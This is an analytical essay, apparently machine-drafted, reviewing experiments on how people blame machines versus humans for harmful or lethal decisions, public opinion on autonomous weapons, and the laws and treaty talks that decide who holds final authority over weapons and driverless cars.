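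The University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*, which summarises an earlier talk, says that in practice several people and systems share control, which makes it harder to say who is accountable. It contrasts this with the usual promise that a human in the loop can always overrule the machine.

A responsibility gap and a moral crumple zone can exist in the same case. If nobody deserves blame for a bombing by an autonomous weapon but a court convicts the officer anyway, the officer is the crumple zone. Sparrow anticipated this when he rejected the idea of a rule holding officers responsible for such weapons.

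The experiments partly support Elish's idea. People blame a human driver more than an automated car when both make a mistake, and mock jurors shifted some of the AI's blame to its user. But blame does not always fall on the nearest human. People also blamed General Smith, who was nowhere near the bombing, and the developer of the hacking AI, who was further from the crime than its user. People who read about fully driverless cars mostly blame manufacturers. People seem to blame the humans who gave the machine its task or should have kept it in check, and the nearest operator is often one of them.

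Elish's claim is also about fairness, and a high blame rating does not show that the blame was undeserved. To test for a crumple zone, researchers would need to vary how much control the operator had. They could tell participants that a soldier had sixty, ten or two seconds to veto a machine's strike on a group of civilians, then ask how much blame the soldier deserved for not using the veto. If the ratings were nearly as high for two seconds as for sixty, people would be blaming the soldier for holding a veto that was almost impossible to use.

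## Why the judgements differ

People held an AI less responsible than a human pilot for bombing prisoners, but blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver when both made the same kind of mistake. A good explanation should account for both findings. Some explanations apply only to particular cases. People may sympathise with a human who cannot bring himself to kill, excuse a pilot whose superiors approved the strike, or judge a robot differently once they remember that engineers programmed it. Four others are more general. People may see less of a mind in a machine, judge it by results instead of intentions, react to how it looks, or doubt that it knows what it is doing.

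The table shows how the simplest version of each explanation would affect judgements of a machine, compared with a human who does the same thing. The last row gives the actual results for the mine, the missile strike and car crashes.

| | Sacrificing one to save more | Holding back | Making an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less of a mind | Milder | Milder | Milder |
| Judged by results | Milder | Harsher | Harsher |
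| Mechanical appearance | Milder | Harsher | No prediction |
| Doubtful knowledge | Milder | Milder | Little difference |
| Actual results | Mine: little difference in later studies. Missile: harsher | Mine: harsher. Missile: slightly milder | Machine alone: harsher. Human also at fault: milder |

No explanation matches the whole of the last row, although judging machines by results comes closest.

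Bigman and Gray's mediation results do not show whether people's beliefs about a machine shape their judgements of it or the other way round. In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, participants saw more moral agency in a driver that saved the larger number, and this choice affected their ratings more than whether the driver was a human or an AI. A better test would change people's beliefs about the machine and measure whether their judgements change too.

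### Giving a machine more of a mind

*Why people judge humans differently from machines* (Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, 2022) reports such a test with 625 people in the United Kingdom. Everyone read a description of "Alice", the main character in the stories that followed. Alice was a human for 118 participants and a machine for the rest. A few words in the description described the machine as having high or low agency, and a high or low capacity to feel.

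Participants then read nine stories and rated how wrong, harmful and intentional Alice's action was. In the deadliest, a tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000 people. Alice can save half of them for certain or try to evacuate everyone, with a 50% chance of success. She tries to evacuate everyone and fails, and many people die. In other stories she plagiarises song lyrics, or swerves to avoid a falling tree and injures a pedestrian.

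The researchers estimated how wrongness (W) depended on harm (H) and intention (I), with all three on a scale from 0 to 1. For the human, they found:

W = 0.16 + 0.20H + 0.37I + 0.23HI

For the four machines together, they found:

W = 0.20 + 0.33H + 0.22I + 0.16HI

The last term adds wrongness to acts that are both harmful and intended. Harm counts for more in the equation for machines, and intention counts for more in the equation for humans. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo also estimated separate equations for machines with high and low agency. The table shows how wrong people would consider the worst possible accident and the worst possible deliberate harm, as calculated from these separate equations.

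| | Accident (H = 1, I = 0) | Deliberate harm (H = 1, I = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| High-agency machine | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| Low-agency machine | 0.58 | 0.80 |

People judged the high-agency machine almost as they judged the human. They were harsher on the low-agency machine for accidents and more lenient towards it for deliberate harm. Averaged over every combination of harm and intention, judgements of the high-agency machine differed from those of the human by 0.03, and judgements of the low-agency machine by 0.07. The capacity to feel had no effect that appeared in both versions of the analysis.

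This result is more useful than "less mind, less blame" because it explains how a lack of agency could make people harsher. If people see little agency in a car, they may not excuse it on the grounds that it meant no harm. The result also fits part of the bombing experiment. EMEX2 could make its own decisions, which suggests high agency, and participants judged its bombing about as wrong as a human's. But the result does not explain why they held EMEX2 less responsible.

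The average gaps are small, and Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo give no margin of error for them. Before calculating the gaps, they dropped every effect that was not significant in both versions of the analysis, which may make the contrast between agency and feeling look sharper than it is. The figures for deliberate harm are the least certain, because the median rating for intention was only 0.2.

Low agency is harder to apply as an explanation in lethal dilemmas. Neither choice in the mine dilemma is an accident, so low agency should make people more lenient towards the robot whichever it chooses. It cannot explain why they blame the robot more than a human for leaving the switch alone.

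The wider literature has a circularity problem. Tok, Powell and Guellaï (2026) reviewed 36 studies in *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* and concluded that people see "partial" moral agency in machines. The degree depends on the machine's behaviour and appearance, on culture, and on the setting, such as a military one. But few of the studies measured perceived moral agency directly, so the review also treats blame as a sign of it. That is reasonable for a survey of the field, but it means that blame cannot be independent evidence that perceived moral agency causes blame.

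### Intentions and results

In *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues proposed that people weigh harm and intention differently for machines than for humans. They gave 5,904 people in the United States dozens of scenarios in which either a human or a machine did the same thing, and concluded that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. They also found that people tend to see a human's action as either clearly intended or clearly not, and a machine's as somewhere in between. People can therefore excuse a human fully for an accident, but a machine only partly.

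The tsunami story comes from this book, where the decision-maker is a politician or an algorithm. It has three versions, each judged by separate groups of about 150 to 200 people:

- The decision-maker tries to save everyone and fails. People judged the politician's decision as more moral than the algorithm's, and the algorithm's as more harmful, although they thought the two were equally intentional.
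- The decision-maker tries to save everyone and succeeds. People again judged the politician's decision as more moral, and this time also as more intentional.
- The decision-maker chooses to save half the town. People saw the politician's decision as more intentional, but rated the two about equally for harm and morality.

Hidalgo and colleagues found similar results when the threat was a forest fire or a hurricane.

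The failed rescue fits their rule, since people were harsher on the algorithm when the result was bad. The successful rescue fits less well, because an algorithm judged by its results should get the highest rating for saving 10,000 people. People might give the politician extra credit for good intentions. But the politician who saved half the town and left 5,000 people to die also seemed to act more intentionally than the algorithm, yet was judged no worse.

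A simpler explanation for all three versions is that people don't want a machine to gamble with lives. Participants judged the algorithm more harshly than the human when it took the risk, regardless of the outcome, but not when it took the safe option. Hidalgo and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that people expect a human to try to save everyone and a machine to be rational. However, both options had the same expected number of survivors, so counting lives alone would give no reason to choose one over the other.

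The results from their road-accident stories, in which someone is hurt but nobody dies, fit the rule better. In one story, a supermarket's delivery driver or driverless car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road. In the other, the driver or driverless car swerves to avoid a falling tree and seriously injures a pedestrian on the pavement. People judged the human driver's action more moral and said more often that they would have done the same. They also rated the accident as more harmful when the car was driverless, especially in the tree story, although the injuries were the same. This agrees with Franklin and colleagues' finding that people blame a machine more when it crashes alone.

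For the mine dilemma, the rule predicts that people will be more lenient towards a robot that saves the four and harsher on one that lets them die. Hidalgo and colleagues repeated the 2015 experiment with 200 people and found only a slight difference in that direction, which could easily be due to chance. The difference was larger in another experiment, in which the person on the track was a relative of the agent, but the increase probably reflects what people expect from family members more than how they judge robots.

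The rule fits the missile strike and the rescue at sea less well. More people condemned the machine for launching the missile than condemned the pilot, and Czech participants judged the android more harshly than the human for saving the two drunk motorboaters. In both cases the machine had made the choice likely to save more lives. Results could explain these judgements only if a guilty person's death counted as a smaller harm, or a child's death as a larger one, and with enough such adjustments the rule could fit almost any judgement.

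### Knowing about the harm

The evidence for the rule also has a more basic weakness, because participants rated the harm and intention in each story themselves, and the stories differed in many other ways. The tsunami story involves more harm than the plagiarism story, but it also involves risk, public office and a different moral rule. A cleaner test is to change only the outcome, or only what the agent knows, within a single story.

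Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, presented 513 people in the United States with a story in which "Jarvis" manages a company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting firm, or a robot that can make its own decisions, and either knows about the pollution or does not. Many local people become seriously ill if the season is dry, but nobody does if rain dilutes the fertiliser.

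Participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, which Stuart and Kneer call the "inverse outcome effect". If people judged machines by results, the illnesses should have increased the robot's blame more than the employee's. When people fell ill, the robot also got less blame than either the employee or the firm.

What Jarvis knew affected people's judgements far more than the outcome did, regardless of whether Jarvis was a human, a firm or a robot. Of the variation that other factors left unexplained, knowledge accounted for about 19% in wrongness ratings and 22% in blame ratings, while the kind of agent accounted for only 0.1% and 4%. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that people judge only humans by what was in their minds.

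The experiment also counts against the idea that people are lenient towards machines because they doubt that machines really know anything. Participants credited the robot with about as much knowledge as the employee. They could have said that it merely "had information" about the pollution, but they did not prefer this description for the robot. The only clear exception was when the robot knew about the pollution and people fell ill, where participants credited it with somewhat less knowledge than the employee, although the story said that both knew.

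Stuart and Kneer suspect that when real damage occurs, people look for a human who can answer for it. That would fit the extra responsibility people assigned to General Smith for sending EMEX2. It would also explain why people judged the robot leniently only when there was real damage.

The inverse outcome effect needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Only about 43 people read each version of the story. The drop in the robot's blame was just significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not quite significant when it did not (p = 0.078). Polluting groundwater is also different from choosing who dies. The strong effect of knowledge is much better supported. It suggests that Hidalgo and colleagues' rule is too general, even if people do excuse accidental harm less readily when a machine causes it.

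### Changing how the machine looks

If people's judgements of a machine depend on how they picture it, changing that picture should change the judgements. Malle and Scheutz tested this in 2016 with drawings that showed the agent in the mine as a man, a humanlike robot, a mechanical robot or a stationary AI. They used identical words to describe the two robots.

In the first experiment, with 633 people, participants blamed the man 20 points more for throwing the switch than for leaving it alone. They blamed the humanlike robot 10 points more for throwing it, and the mechanical robot 7 points less. Malle and Scheutz concluded that only a mechanical robot produces the asymmetry. They suggest that such a robot seems more rational and less troubled by guilt, so people accept the sacrifice more readily from it.

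The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Judgements of the mechanical robot differed reliably from those of the man, and judgements of the humanlike robot did not, but the important comparison is between the two robots. Judgements of them differed by about 18 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.11). The effect also disappeared when the story described directing the train "toward the single miner" instead of onto the side rail.

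Malle and Scheutz report that a second experiment, with 941 people, failed to repeat the result. Participants blamed both agents more for throwing the switch than for not throwing it, by 18 points for the man and 13 for the mechanical robot. In a third experiment, with 423 people, the agent could drop a heavy cart onto the tracks to slow the train. The man got 18 points more blame for doing this than for not doing it, and the mechanical robot got 5 points less, but the result again fell short of significance (p = 0.08). The difference was in the same direction in all three experiments, which makes an effect of appearance plausible but does not establish it.

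The photographs in *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* produced a different pattern in means-end dilemmas such as Footbridge. People rated the two creepiest robots about a third of a point lower on a seven-point scale than the human and the pleasant-looking robot for making the sacrifice, and about a third of a point higher for refusing it. But one of these two robots looked plainly mechanical, and it contributed most to the effect. By Malle and Scheutz's account, people should have judged it more leniently for making the sacrifice.

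The kind of dilemma may explain the conflict, since pushing a man off a bridge is more personal than throwing a switch. But one study also used drawings and asked about blame, while the other used photographs and asked how moral the decision was. A follow-up to the photograph study, with 221 library visitors and computer-generated faces, found no effect, but with fewer than 30 people per group, it was too small to show that photographs are necessary.

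The photograph study is more informative about perceived minds. The creepiest robot seemed to people to have nearly as much of a mind as the human, while the other creepy robot seemed to have no more of one than the less creepy robots. Adjusting for mind ratings hardly changed the pattern. Adjusting for creepiness removed the effect for making the sacrifice but not for refusing it. So appearance can probably affect moral judgement without changing how much of a mind people see, but people do not reliably judge a more humanlike robot more like a human.

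Of the four explanations, perceived agency has the best support from experiments that manipulated the supposed cause, but mainly for accidents. Appearance may also explain part of the difference in dilemmas. Neither can explain why people judged the machine more harshly than the pilot for launching the missile but not for cancelling it. Explaining this pattern still requires factors specific to the situation, such as the role of the pilot's superiors. A general theory also has to explain cases with no difference, such as the null results of Meier and colleagues.

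### Stories and real encounters

In nearly all of these experiments, people judge a machine they have only read about. In *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 162 studies to compare how people respond to human and artificial partners that perform equally well. Participants interacted with the partner or imagined doing so. The figures below can be read like Cohen's d.

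| What people attributed to the partner | Artificial partner compared with human | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | −0.71 | 11 |
| Responsibility, all studies | −0.51 | 12 |
| Responsibility, imagined encounters | −0.63 | 9 |
| Responsibility, live encounters in a laboratory | −0.19 | 3 |

People rate machines lower than humans on both agency and responsibility. This fits the idea that people hold a machine less responsible because they see less agency in it, but it doesn't show that one causes the other. The average also obscures cases in which people are harsher on machines, such as when a self-driving car crashes alone.

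The measured difference in responsibility between machines and humans is larger in imagined encounters than in live ones, so vignettes may overstate it. People may think of a machine as a mere tool when they read about it, but respond to it more like a partner when it is in front of them. However, with only three live studies, the true difference in live encounters could be anywhere from −0.59 to +0.21, so it could be about as large as in imagined ones. Laboratory tasks also rarely involve killing anybody. Zhou and colleagues found no reliable difference in trust, which suggests that people can rely on a machine about as much as on a human without holding it equally responsible.

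### What people now picture

The machine in the mine story is an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot". In 2016, people judged a machine called an "AI" much as they judged the man. Malle and Scheutz guessed that most people had no clear picture of an AI and so applied the standards they use for humans. That guess is out of date now that many people have used a chatbot.

Newer ratings suggest that people still attribute much the same kind of mind to machines. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 26 entities and gave the AI systems low to moderate agency and little capacity to feel. They rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. Participants in the third drawing experiment had also credited robots with moderate agency and very little feeling. If moral judgements of machines depend on perceived agency, the older results may therefore hold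 up better than the descriptions of machines used in those studies.

But people now know more kinds of machine, and see different amounts of mind in them. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* notes that people see more agency in chatbots than in voice assistants such as Alexa, but less than in more autonomous systems. They see slightly more feeling in Replika, a companion chatbot. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed millions of news articles and social media posts and interviewed AI professionals. They found that ideas of AI ranged from a passive tool to a humanlike "digital mind".

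In 2026, one reader of the mine story might therefore picture a factory arm, another a humanoid robot, and a third something like ChatGPT with control of the switch. If perceived agency affects judgement as much as Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo's results suggest, these readers could judge the same robot differently without disagreeing about morality. The phrase "advanced robot" is no longer a good guide to what a participant has in mind, and may never have been. Researchers could ask participants to describe the machine they pictured, and compare the judgements of those who imagined a tool with those who imagined something closer to a colleague.

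## Where societies place the final decision

Governments have been more willing to accept driverless cars than autonomous weapons, even though Bigman and Gray's participants objected at least as strongly to a computer driving a car as to one firing a missile. People in several American and Chinese cities can hail a taxi with no human driver, while dozens of governments are pressing for a treaty to limit weapons that choose their own targets. Either public opinion about weapons differs from what the study's vignettes suggest, or something other than opinion determines who gets final authority.

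### How firm is the opposition to autonomous weapons?

In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that most Americans, including most of the military personnel she surveyed, opposed fully autonomous weapons, as she recalls in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016). An Ipsos poll across 26 countries found 61% against using such weapons in war and 22% in favour (*Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*). These polls told respondents little beyond that the weapon would pick its own targets, so people may have objected because a machine decides, because they expected it to hit the wrong people, or because they dislike weapons in general.

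Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, asked a version of Carpenter's question but gave some participants extra information, such as that the weapons were more effective than others or would protect American troops. Without such information, participants opposed the weapons, much as Carpenter's had, but support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary.

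Carpenter objected that all the added information favoured the weapons. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that since people started out opposed, the useful test was whether favourable information could change their minds. The disagreement has some legal importance because the Martens Clause, a provision of the laws of war, appeals to the "dictates of public conscience", and campaigners cite polls as evidence that autonomous weapons violate it. Horowitz thought it was too early to draw that conclusion while opinion depended so much on context.

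The information about protecting troops is a poor test of whether people will let a machine decide, because a remotely piloted drone also keeps soldiers out of danger. Someone persuaded by this information may want soldiers off the battlefield but still want a human to choose the target.

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, avoided this problem by offering two drones that protected the troops equally well. Their 999 American participants read about a UN force that was fighting Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria and had found a suspected training camp in a village. The commander could send a drone whose human pilot picked the target or one whose computer program did. Either might mistake civilians for insurgents. The table shows how participants' choices varied with what they read about that risk.

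| Risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents | Preferred the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Not stated | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | about 13% |
| Somewhat higher for the piloted drone | about 61% |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | about 66% |

The first figure is reported directly, and the other three are estimates calculated from the reported odds ratios. In the second row, for instance, the odds of 7 to 93 roughly double, which gives about 13%.

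A modest advantage in accuracy was enough to persuade most participants to favor the machine. Bigman and Gray found a similar shift when people had to choose between a doctor and a more accurate computer.

But accuracy explains only part of the preference. When the risks were equal, nearly nine in ten participants wanted the human pilot. About a third still did when the piloted drone was much more dangerous to civilians, which was not reliably different from the share when it was only somewhat more dangerous. Some of them may have doubted the figures, but others probably agreed with the participant who wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands".

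In a separate survey of 300 people, participants guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify its target about 55% of the time and the piloted one about 37%. Opposition to autonomous weapons in an ordinary poll therefore includes a good deal of pessimism about the technology. That part of the opposition would fade if the weapons proved accurate, but an objection to machines killing people at all would not.

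Responsibility affected people's preferences less than the philosophical debate about responsibility gaps might suggest. A fifth group read that the risks were equal and that officers in the chain of command would answer for unlawful civilian deaths. They were no more willing to choose the autonomous drone than people who read only that the risks were equal. In another survey of 1,037 people, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but those people were no less likely to prefer that drone.

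The evidence on human dignity is mixed. Participants who cared more about it were less likely to choose the autonomous drone, but many set the concern aside when the piloted drone was riskier. In the survey of 1,037 people, 41% called it less ethical for a program to do the killing, while 71% saw no difference in dignity. People may have a moral objection to killing by machines without describing it, as philosophers do, in terms of dignity.

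The effect of accuracy also appears outside the United States. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Mind over Metal*, ran a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries responded similarly to information about risk. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Support was highest in China.

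### When other countries have the weapons

Gallup asked 3,128 American adults in spring 2025 about developing "AI-enabled weapons". Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that 39% were in favour and 48% against. If another country was developing them, support rose to 53%, and strong support rose from 12% to 25%.

Those 14 points look like the effect of rivalry, but they are weaker evidence than a randomised experiment would provide, because people who hear a second question that adds a foreign competitor can easily guess what is supposed to matter. The question was also about developing weapons that use AI, which don't necessarily decide whom to kill. A person could support a better targeting computer because of rivalry and still insist that an officer give the order.

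For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries in January 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were on a scale from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units "without human intervention". This fully autonomous system received the lowest rating in every country. Removing human oversight lowered ratings more when the system was lethal than when it was not.

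Even so, the United Kingdom was the only country where the autonomous system's average rating, 3.89, fell below 4, the middle of the scale. This seems inconsistent with the 61% opposition in the Ipsos poll. Opinion may have softened, but the questions were also very different. Jungherr and colleagues described a defensive system attacking enemy units, with no civilians in sight, and people who would accept that might not accept an autonomous drone over a village.

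People's general opinion of AI predicted their answers best. Those who expected AI to benefit society were more favourable to all kinds of military AI. Even for the fully autonomous system, this expectation mattered about four times as much as a principled objection to machines making life-and-death decisions. People who saw greater risks in AI were also somewhat more supportive. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may fear AI because it is powerful, and so want their own army to have it. This explanation is consistent with the Gallup result, but a single survey can't confirm it.

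Much of the opposition to autonomous weapons depends on beliefs about accuracy and about what other countries are doing. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, argue that how stable these attitudes are depends on moral conviction and on whether people care about the nature of the weapon or its results. By that reasoning, the one-third of participants who refused even a much safer autonomous drone are the most likely to keep their view.

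### What the rules for weapons require

The main American rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which the department rewrote in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a human to approve every strike, though people often read it that way. An officer who decides when and where to activate a weapon may be exercising appropriate judgment even if the weapon then selects its own targets. In that case the officer has final authority over whether to start the attack, but not over who is killed.

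The directive adds mostly procedure. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before its first use in the field, unless it belongs to an exempt class. One exempt class covers systems that defend bases or ships against sudden attacks while an operator supervises. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

A company that supplies the AI can try to impose a stricter rule. In early 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a public dispute with the Pentagon over limits the company wanted on military use. It wanted to exclude fully autonomous weapons, among other uses, arguing that current models were too unreliable for them. Like many objections in the drone experiment, this one would no longer apply if the technology became good enough. A supplier's terms are also a fragile way to keep a human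 in charge, because the government can turn to another supplier.

No treaty specifically requires a human to make or approve the decision to kill. Governments have discussed such a treaty for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already has protocols on particular weapons. A week before the convention's review conference in November 2026, prospects for a treaty looked good. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru had proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years to produce a draft protocol by 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the issue. In *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, Løvold (2026) treats the resolution as evidence of broad support for international controls.

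The conference did not agree to negotiate a treaty. It works by consensus, so one government can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened over the final night. At around two in the morning, it still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "including prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. Løvold is critical of the outcome, but the final wording confirms that the conference did not commit to negotiations.

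A group of government experts will draft an instrument on autonomous weapons during 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia thought existing law was sufficient. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the compromise a "significant step forward". In a statement issued as the conference was ending, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which wants binding rules that preserve meaningful human control, regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

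Voluntary norms have also gained little support among the strongest military powers. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States declined to sign a joint declaration at an international summit in Spain on responsible military AI.

Differences in public opinion look much too small to explain why governments disagree about a treaty on autonomous weapons. Brazil was one of seven countries that led the push for a binding protocol, yet the Ipsos poll found less opposition to these weapons there (46%) than in the United States (52%), which resisted the protocol. Opposition in China was 60%, close to the 64% in Mexico, another of the seven. Only a few countries can be compared this way, and the poll is older than the conference.

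### A promise about nuclear weapons and a law with an exception

Rival powers have agreed on human control in one case. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their political statement is not a treaty and includes no way to verify compliance. It needs little verification, because each government has its own reasons not to let a computer start a nuclear war. A computer that acted on a false alarm could get its own country destroyed. Removing human control from small drones poses a much smaller risk to an army's own survival.

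The European Union's AI Act has a more detailed rule on human control. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate, the person in charge must be able to ignore or reverse the system's output, or stop the system. Under the article, overseers should also remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, which can turn their veto into a formality.

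These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as sorting emergency patients by urgency, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight will not cover weapons, because the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. Its preamble says that international law is the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force, which leaves the matter to talks like those that stalled in Geneva. The oversight rules also don't apply directly to cars, which the EU regulates under separate vehicle law. Europe's most general rule on human oversight therefore doesn't directly cover either of the machines that appear most often in experiments on lethal choices.

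### Taxis without drivers

Some governments have openly allowed machines to make the final decision on the roads. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later in other American cities, and Baidu runs a similar service in China. Remote staff can advise a Waymo car when, for example, it meets a closed road, but they do not steer it. If a child runs out in front of the car, there is no time to consult the staff, so the software makes the final decision.

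Lawmakers can still decide in advance how the machine should choose. A 2021 German law requires an autonomous vehicle to put human life above other interests when it can't avoid doing some damage. If every option endangers a human life, the vehicle may not weigh people by personal characteristics such as age. The law also requires a human supervisor who can switch the vehicle off remotely. The supervisor has some control over the journey but very little over a crash, and the legislature, rather than the software or its maker, decides the hardest moral question.

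The contrast between war and roads is therefore less sharp than it first appears. Neither American weapons policy nor the rules for driverless taxis require a human to approve each decision that could kill someone. Armies are also using more automation, regardless of what diplomats decide. Jungherr and colleagues describe autonomous drones as important to Ukraine's defence, and cite reports that American air strikes on Iran in 2026 relied on AI to help select targets. The clearest difference is political, in that governments openly license driverless taxis, while autonomous weapons face an organised international campaign and officials still promise human judgement over them.

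### Why war and roads differ

With only two cases to compare, almost any difference between roads and war could be the cause. Some candidates nevertheless fit better than others.

One difference between autonomous weapons and self-driving taxis is that only the weapons are meant to kill. Bigman and Gray told their participants that driving involves life-and-death decisions, but someone ordering a ride to the airport gets no such reminder and may think of the taxi as transport with a certain accident rate. Regulators mostly do the same, since they license a car to drive and only incidentally to choose between victims. This would explain how people can be strongly averse to a machine making lethal choices in traffic, yet hardly think about it when they get into the car.

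Safety records are another plausible cause, since people in the drone experiment changed their minds when they learned that the machine made fewer mistakes. Researchers can compare the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers on similar roads, and Waymo's own researchers have reported far fewer injury crashes per mile for its cars. Autonomous weapons have no comparable record, because armies keep much of the relevant data secret, the enemy tries to deceive the sensors, and the two sides often dispute who was a civilian.

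The safety record of driverless taxis cannot explain why governments first allowed them. In the United States, roughly 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 5% chance of covering 250 million miles without a death, so a fleet would need to drive at least that far to show convincingly that it was less deadly. Waymo's cars had driven nowhere near that distance without a human driver when the Phoenix service opened. Regulators accepted the taxis on weaker evidence, and later evidence of safety probably helped them spread.

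The need for speed is a reason to let machines decide, both on the road and in war. A car may have to brake within a second, while a human who has stopped paying attention can need many seconds to take over. A ship under missile attack may not have time for an officer to approve each shot, which is presumably why the American directive exempts some defensive systems from its review. Speed can therefore explain why some weapons are more automated than others, but not why the rules are more permissive on the road than in war.

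Military rivalry explains the lack of a treaty fairly well. A city that bans driverless taxis gives up some convenience and perhaps some safety, but a government that gives up autonomous weapons while its enemy keeps them might lose a battle, or fear that it will. In principle, a treaty solves this by binding both sides, but compliance would be hard to verify. A drone that waits for a pilot's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update could remove the approval step. Rivalry cannot explain the opposition to autonomous weapons, though, since it gives governments a reason to build them. If rivalry were the only influence, societies would restrict autonomous machines less in war than on the roads.

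Liability makes driverless taxis easier to accept, at least for governments. When one kills a pedestrian, the family can sue a company that has money and insurance. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also makes a company answerable for how an authorised car drives itself, and protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for it. The family of a civilian killed by a foreign army's drone usually has no such remedy. Telling people that officers would be held accountable did not make them more likely to choose the autonomous drone, so the public may care less about liability than lawyers do. Liability probably affects acceptance through governments and insurers rather than through popular moral judgement.

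Commercial interest may be the most important reason societies allow driverless cars on the roads. A taxi company can save a lot of money by not paying drivers, so it has a strong reason to lobby for permits and to keep funding development through years of losses. Arms manufacturers have commercial interests too, but they sell to a few governments, which set the terms. A taxi company also doesn't need most people's approval. If only one person in five is willing to ride without a driver, that is still a large market in a city of several million, though the other four will also encounter the cars when they cross the street.

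## Whether these judgements should settle who holds final authority

Bigman and Gray's participants preferred a human to a computer for deciding about surgery, parole and missile strikes. This preference supports giving humans final authority only if popular moral judgement is a good guide to who should hold it, and people who argue from such preferences often leave out that premise. Popular moral judgement does seem a better guide than commercial interest or military rivalry, which help explain who holds final authority but not who ought to.

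The argument also has to rest on judgements about who may decide, which most of the findings about blame don't measure. People blame a repair robot more than a repairman for letting four miners die, although most think both should throw the switch to save them. This could be a reason to keep robots away from such decisions, but it could equally be a reason for manufacturers to build robots that throw the switch.

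### Does the aversion reflect a good reason?

People who object to machines making lethal decisions may have noticed a real moral reason, even if they can't put it into words. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) defend a version of this view in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. They think philosophers' arguments against autonomous weapons are often weak, but that two better objections support the common aversion. One is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules for a program to follow. The other is that even a machine that always chose the right target would not choose it for the right reasons.

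Their example is a racist who joins the army in a just war because he wants to kill people of the enemy's ethnicity. He obeys the laws of war and kills only enemy soldiers, but something still seems wrong with sending him. Like him, a machine doesn't act on moral reasons, though it doesn't hate anyone.

The example is persuasive as long as nothing else is at stake. Suppose the racist would kill two civilians by mistake during the war, and a decent but less careful soldier would kill twenty. A commander who sent the decent soldier because of his better motives would let eighteen more civilians die. Motives may matter, but it is hard to believe they matter that much. Purves and colleagues could accept this, since they offer a reason against autonomous weapons that other reasons might outweigh.

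The objection about rules has weakened more over time. Developers now train AI systems on examples instead of writing rules for everything the systems do, so a machine might learn moral distinctions that nobody could state as rules. Checking what the machine had learned would still be hard.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects these objections and Sparrow's argument about the responsibility gap, arguing that both rely on an incoherent idea of a machine that makes real decisions but bears no responsibility for them. If the weapon only does what people built and sent it to do, the reasons that count are theirs, which may be good, such as defending a city. But those people chose a general policy, and none of them considered the particular person the weapon killed.

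Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, and the philosopher Peter Asaro both appealed to dignity in the early 2010s to argue that a machine should not have the power of life and death over a person. On this view, someone about to be killed is owed at least another human's judgement that the killing is justified. Much ordinary warfare fails that test too. Hardly anyone has proposed banning artillery, yet a crew that shells a map reference doesn't consider the people there one by one.

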